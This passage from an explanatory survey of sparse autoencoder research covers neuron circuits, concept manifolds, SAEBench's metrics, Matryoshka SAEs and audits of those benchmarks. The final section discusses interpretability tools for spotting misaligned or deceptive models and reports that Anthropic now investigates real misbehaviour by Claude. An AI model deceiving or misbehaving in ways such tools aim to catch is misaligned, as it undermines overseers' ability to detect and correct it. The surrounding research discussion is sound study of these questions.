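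They also repeated the Dallas example. They picked 23 of 257 influential neurons by hand, and these fell into six groups that match those in earlier work with transcoders, including "Texas" and "say Austin". Turning a group up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. One neuron alone could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

Arora and colleagues' result removes one argument for preferring SAE latents, since researchers adopted SAEs largely in the belief that neurons were a poor basis. Neurons are also part of the model, so there is no reconstruction error and no dictionary size to choose. But a sparse circuit can still be hard to read. One of the neurons in the "say Austin" group is described as "words ending in 'un'", and most of the 257 neurons were left out of the hand-picked set. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that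 a reasonably thorough circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their result also doesn't show that neurons are atomic.

### Curved shapes

A reader of the July 2024 stitching post asked whether the latents that result from splitting are separate alternatives or together define a space, as red, green and blue do for colour. The reader suggested checking the days of the week. Someone, apparently one of the authors, replied that a single weekday latent in the 768-latent SAE splits into latents for individual days in the 49,152-latent SAE. The larger SAE also had latents for several days at once, and the original latent lay close to the average of the individual-day latents.

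Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) take up this question for curved shapes in general, which they call manifolds, in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*. The paper came from Goodfire in April 2026, and the company published a plain-language version in May. Tigges did not co-write either one. Some of his collaborators are authors, including Atticus Geiger from the sentiment paper and Can Rager from SAEBench, but their views are not evidence of what Tigges thinks.

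They distinguish three ways an SAE can represent a shape such as the weekday circle. In compact capture, a few latents span the space that contains the shape, and their strengths work like coordinates. In shattering, each latent covers a separate part of the shape, such as one day. Dilution lies in between, with many partly redundant latents covering overlapping parts. In an artificial dataset with 48 known shapes, the SAE moved from shattering through capture to dilution as the researchers allowed more active latents, and it captured the shapes best with about four.

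They found dilution in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained five types of SAE and counted how many latents it took to rebuild the shapes for concepts like days, colours and years. Accuracy kept improving as they used more latents, well past the number of dimensions each shape occupies. To represent years, most of the SAEs had some latents for the last digit, which activate every ten years, and others for the decade. Goodfire's May post, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, gives a simpler example, in which a latent for cold weather covers one end of a temperature curve and a latent for extreme heat covers the other.

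If this is right, two SAEs can learn different dictionaries without either being wrong. Bhalla and colleagues compare this to tiling a surface, which can be done in many ways, and suggest that it explains why dictionaries are unstable between training runs. It would also explain some feature splitting, since a continuous curve has no smallest piece and a bigger dictionary can always divide it more finely. Canonical units could still exist, but they would be whole shapes, so a list of single directions would not contain them. The account fits temperature better than Einstein, whose parts look like separate properties rather than stretches of a curve.

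Researchers still dispute how often models use the curves themselves. Bhalla and colleagues moved activations from Wednesday to Thursday and saw the output probabilities change smoothly, but that could also happen if the model just shifted probability from one day to the other. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim found in the same model that the points in between had no meaning of their own.

Bhalla and colleagues tried several ways to find the latents that belong to the same shape, using three shapes with three latents each. Cosine similarity between decoder directions failed, while statistics on which latents are active together worked much better. This matters for stitching, which relies on cosine similarity to decide which latents are new. If latents for neighbouring parts of a shape can point in quite different directions, some of the latents that stitching labels novel may be further pieces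 of a shape that the smaller SAE already partly covers. Adding one would still lower the error, so the smaller SAE would still be incomplete, but the missing part wouldn't be a new concept.

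## Testing SAEs on practical tasks, 2024 to 2026

In July 2024 Bussmann and Leask wrote in their stitching post that researchers had no good measures of SAE quality, and admitted that they hadn't tried their own SAEs on specific tasks. Karvonen and colleagues, including Tigges, released a first version of SAEBench that December to address the same problem. Developers kept publishing new SAE designs, but most showed only that their designs improved reconstruction at a given sparsity. Karvonen and colleagues wanted to test SAEs on downstream tasks as well, and to check for known faults that reconstruction error doesn't reveal. They published the full paper in March 2025, with a retrained set of SAEs.

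### What reconstruction leaves out

Karvonen and colleagues call good reconstruction at a given sparsity necessary but not sufficient. It is necessary because latents can't explain information that the SAE discards. It isn't sufficient because an SAE with unlimited latents could get a perfect score by giving every activation its own latent. "Paris" in two different sentences would then activate unrelated latents, which wouldn't show what the two uses have in common.

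SAEBench's own reconstruction measure is loss recovered, one of the core metrics that Tigges helped implement. The researchers replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and see how much worse the model gets at predicting the next token:

loss recovered = (H* − H0) / (H_orig − H0)

H_orig is the model's normal prediction loss, H* is its loss with the reconstructions, and H0 is its loss when the activations are all zero. If these are 2.5, 2.8 and 12.5, the score is (2.8 − 12.5) / (2.5 − 12.5) = 0.97. This is close to a perfect score of 1 only because zeroing a whole layer does so much damage. A loss that is 0.3 higher means the model typically gives the correct token about a quarter less probability.

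### The eight measures

| Heading | Measure | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Concept detection | Sparse probing | A few latents, or just one, are enough to classify a known concept |
| Concept detection | Feature absorption (reversed) | The latent for a general concept activates wherever the concept is present |
| Interpretability | Automated interpretability | A language model can predict from a short description when a latent activates |
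| Reconstruction | Loss recovered | The model still predicts text well from the SAE's reconstructions |
| Disentanglement | Unlearning | Researchers can suppress dangerous biology knowledge and little else |
| Disentanglement | Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Ablating a few latents removes a classifier's bias |
| Disentanglement | Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Ablating one class's latents leaves the other classes alone |
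| Disentanglement | RAVEL | Researchers can make the model place Paris in Japan while it still says Parisians speak French |

Karvonen and colleagues describe sparse probing and absorption as diagnostics and most of the other tests as practically relevant. The second description is a little generous, because only unlearning and SCR closely resemble a task somebody wants done. The unlearning test is also narrow, because Gemma-2-2B was capable enough for only one of the existing test sets.

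### Feature absorption

Absorption can occur whenever one concept implies another. The word "short" always starts with S, so an SAE with separate latents for "short" and "starts with S" would activate both on that word. If the SAE adds the S direction to the "short" latent, it can leave the "starts with S" latent off. The reconstruction is just as good and L0 is lower, so training favours the change.

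The result is worse than an ordinary narrow latent because it is hard to notice. A researcher who looked at the latent's top examples would label it "starts with S", but it might fail to activate on an arbitrary 5% of words that start with S.

David Chanin and others had described the problem earlier in 2024, and SAEBench adapts their test. The researchers train a classifier on the residual stream for each first letter and treat its direction as the correct one, much as the sentiment study fitted a direction from labelled words. They then find the SAE's main latents for that letter and check them on words the classifier gets right. If the main latents contribute 0.5 along the S direction on "short" and other latents contribute 1.5, the absorption score for that word is 1.5 / (1.5 + 0.5) = 0.75. SAEBench averages these scores over all such words and subtracts the result from one, so a higher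 final score is better.

An SAE can do well on the test for the wrong reason. In the December 2024 release, the basic ReLU design showed less absorption than newer ones, but it showed the most after Karvonen and colleagues improved its training. They think the early result came from a large number of dead latents, which never activate.

### Removing one concept at a time

SCR starts with a classifier that has learned a bias. In one version, the researchers train it to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it can succeed by detecting gender. They use a second classifier, trained on gender, to pick the latents most relevant to gender, and then ablate them. Finally they test the biased classifier on biographies that include female professors and male nurses:

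SCR = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

A_base is the biased classifier's accuracy before the ablation, A_abl is its accuracy afterwards, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained on unbiased data. If these are 65%, 77% and 95%, the score is 12/30 = 0.4, meaning the ablation closed 40% of the gap between A_base and A_oracle.

In the original version of this method, by Samuel Marks and others, a person read the latents and decided which to remove. Karvonen and colleagues automated that step to save money and avoid relying on a language model's judgement. But the automated version needs gender labels, and anyone who has them could correct the bias in simpler ways, such as balancing the training data. So SCR measures whether an SAE separates gender from profession, but it is weaker evidence that an SAE is the best tool for removing the bias.

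TPP extends the idea to datasets without a built-in bias. The researchers train one classifier per class, for instance for accountants, architects, attorneys, dentists and filmmakers. If ablating the dentist latents lowers the dentist classifier's accuracy by 20 points and the others' by an average of 3, the score for dentists is 0.17. (The formula in the paper has the opposite sign, but the text makes clear that higher is better.)

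Both tests set latents to zero instead of pushing them to unusual values. Zeroing is stricter because a strong push on one latent may change the output even when many others also carry the concept. Zeroing removes a concept completely only if the researchers have found all of its latents. The main results use 20 latents, which Karvonen and colleagues consider a practical number for a person to inspect.

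Karvonen and colleagues found an early sign of a possible problem with TPP. SAEs they trained on a copy of Pythia-1B with random weights, which had learned nothing, scored higher on TPP than SAEs for the trained model. They cautioned against blaming the measure, because classifiers on the random model start from a lower accuracy and TPP is meant for comparing SAEs on the same model.

### Matryoshka SAEs

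Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs on one layer each of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. Each SAE had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and all of them saw the same data in the same order.

The Matryoshka SAE, which Bussmann and others had introduced in December 2024, stood out from the other designs. It nests small dictionaries inside larger ones, like Russian dolls. For example, training might require the first 2,048 latents to reconstruct the activation on their own, then the first 8,192, then all 32,768, and minimize the sum of the three errors. This should discourage absorption. If "starts with S" is in the smallest dictionary and "short" is not, the smallest dictionary needs the "starts with S" latent to reconstruct the word "short".

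With 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B and an L0 between 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight measures: absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. Karvonen and colleagues reported a lead of 30% to 40% on SCR and absorption. Matryoshka SAEs were slightly worse at reconstruction than the leading designs, ranking fifth of seven at low L0, so a developer who compared only reconstruction and sparsity would not have chosen them.

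Larger dictionaries generally improved loss recovered and automated interpretability, but for most designs they made absorption and SCR worse. The researchers suspect that larger SAEs split concepts across more latents, because the decline in SCR persisted when they varied the number of ablated latents up to 500. It doesn't seem to occur only because ablating 20 latents removes a smaller share of a larger dictionary. Matryoshka SAEs mostly avoided the decline.

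The advantage often disappeared at an L0 above 200, and Matryoshka SAEs had no lead on SCR in Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues think the smaller model represents concepts like professions too weakly for the test to work. That is plausible, but it means the main result comes from one layer of one model.

### Are SAEs better than simpler tools?

SAEBench mostly compares SAEs with one another, so the best SAE could still be worse than a method that doesn't use SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues say that such baselines do beat SAEs on several of their tasks. For RAVEL, they report that a supervised method scores 0.87. That method builds on distributed alignment search, which also gave the strongest control over sentiment in 2023. For sparse probing, all the SAEs beat a classifier that uses a single coordinate of the residual stream, which scores 0.65, but this is a weak baseline because nobody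 expects one coordinate to carry a concept.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues set a harder test. They collected 113 classification datasets, with tasks such as deciding whether a headline ran on the front page. They trained one set of classifiers directly on Gemma-2-9B's activations and another on 16 or 128 SAE latents. The activations already contain all the information in the latents, but the hope was that latents would make the relevant concept easier to find when training data was scarce or poor.

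Kantamneni and colleagues compared the test results of two imagined researchers, one who had only the five ordinary methods and one who also had SAE classifiers. Each researcher used whichever method was most accurate on separate validation data. This avoided making SAEs look good by trying many versions and reporting the one that did best on the test data.

With plenty of balanced data, the first researcher would choose an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 datasets and do slightly worse on average. Cutting the training data to as few as two examples didn't help the SAEs, and neither did making one class rare. For mislabelled training data and for test data that differed from the training data, Kantamneni and colleagues compared an SAE classifier directly with logistic regression, because the validation data would have been misleading. The SAE classifier had no advantage when the data was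 mislabelled, and it often did worse when the test examples were different, for instance in another language.

The SAE latents used for classification were sometimes irrelevant to the task. For example, one of the eight latents in a classifier for the phrase "living room" responded to materials used in scientific experiments. Removing the less relevant latents helped a little on that task. SAEs looked promising for spotting badly labelled datasets, but simple baselines gave similar results.

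This is strong evidence against using current SAEs for ordinary classification. It is weaker evidence on whether SAEs can help find concepts that nobody has labelled, since all these tasks start from labels. Kantamneni and colleagues don't rule out that SAEs are useful elsewhere. Neel Nanda, the senior author of SAEBench, also co-wrote this study.

### The 2026 audit

Chanin (2026) then challenged SAEBench itself. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* checked most of the benchmark's measures, including a new version of sparse probing that uses the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues. Chanin is a co-author of SAEBench and, like Tigges, has worked at Decode Research.

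In one check, Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed, and used the spread of the scores to calculate how far apart two SAEs' scores must be for a single run of each to distinguish them. The last two rows below give the results of the same formula for SAEBench's preferred setting of 20 latents.

| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
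| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Original sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 20 latents | 0.263 | 0.03 |
| TPP, 20 latents | 0.045 | 0.06 |

For TPP, the smallest reliable difference is larger than the score.

Chanin also tracked four SAEs during training, when scores on a good measure should improve. TPP scores with 50 or more latents got worse for all four. SCR scores got worse for the two BatchTopK SAEs, whether the test ablated 10 latents, which Chanin treats as standard, or 20. The measures may not be at fault, because training might spread gender over more latents, so that ablating 20 of them would remove less of it.

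Synthetic data helps to settle this because the true directions are known. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 directions and compared their scores with how closely their latents matched those directions. Sparse probing did fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 on most of the relevant tasks. TPP using 10 latents had almost no correlation with quality (−0.03). SCR's correlation was 0.65 when using 10 latents and −0.64 when using 500. Chanin also built a perfect SAE from the true directions, and on SCR with 10 latents it scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

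Chanin recommends dropping both measures, but the case against TPP is stronger than the case against SCR. SCR's correlation with quality was still positive at 20 latents, although at 10 latents it ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 across variants of the artificial data, each with only five trained SAEs. SCR can also detect a fault that some of the recommended measures miss. When Chanin shuffled a real SAE's decoder directions, so that its latents pointed the wrong way, SCR fell from 0.21 to about zero, while sparse probing and automated interpretability scores hardly changed because those tests never use the decoder.

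Without SCR and TPP, the Matryoshka result rests on RAVEL, sparse probing and absorption. RAVEL is among the measures Chanin recommends. The SAEBench release notes describe Matryoshka SAEs only as near the best on sparse probing. Chanin did not audit absorption because it diagnoses one particular fault. Matryoshka SAEs probably still have an advantage, but the evidence for it is weaker than it appeared from five wins out of eight. There is also much less evidence that larger dictionaries separate concepts less well, since that claim relied heavily on SCR. The argument that reconstruction isn't sufficient doesn't depend on SCR or TPP.

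Small improvements are harder for developers to measure. Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka variants three times each, and only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished them. Four of those seven were reconstruction measures, the kind of proxy that SAEBench was meant to move beyond.

### Tools for later use

Tigges, writing alone, has also argued that some interpretability work is worth doing before it has an obvious use. He was responding to an April 2025 post by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*. Greenblatt thought that a suspicious pattern inside a model would rarely persuade decision-makers to take costly action, even if the method used to find it was well supported, and that they would usually need to see the model do something bad. He advised researchers who study model internals to think about how people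 would eventually use their methods and to change course if necessary.

In a comment, Tigges agreed that the first convincing evidence would have to be behavioural, but he did not entirely agree with the advice. He expected researchers to keep finding worrying signs inside models, and others to largely ignore them until someone caught a model misbehaving in a way that anyone could understand. People would then look for the causes and for earlier signs, and the neglected tools would suddenly matter. He concluded that the tools were worth developing "even if their use isn't immediately apparent".

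Greenblatt replied that he wasn't calling such tools useless. He agreed that a tool would become more convincing if it detected misbehaviour that people had already confirmed, but doubted that this would make much difference unless it happened many times in deployed models.

Tigges's argument gives less reason to require that a tool be useful now, but the tool still has to work. He included the condition that interpretability tools are "indeed predictive", which researchers have to test. If an ordinary classifier detects deception as well as an SAE does, it makes sense to develop the classifier in advance. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes a shift at Anthropic towards work likely to affect safety within 18 months, partly because the team now has to investigate real misbehaviour by Claude.
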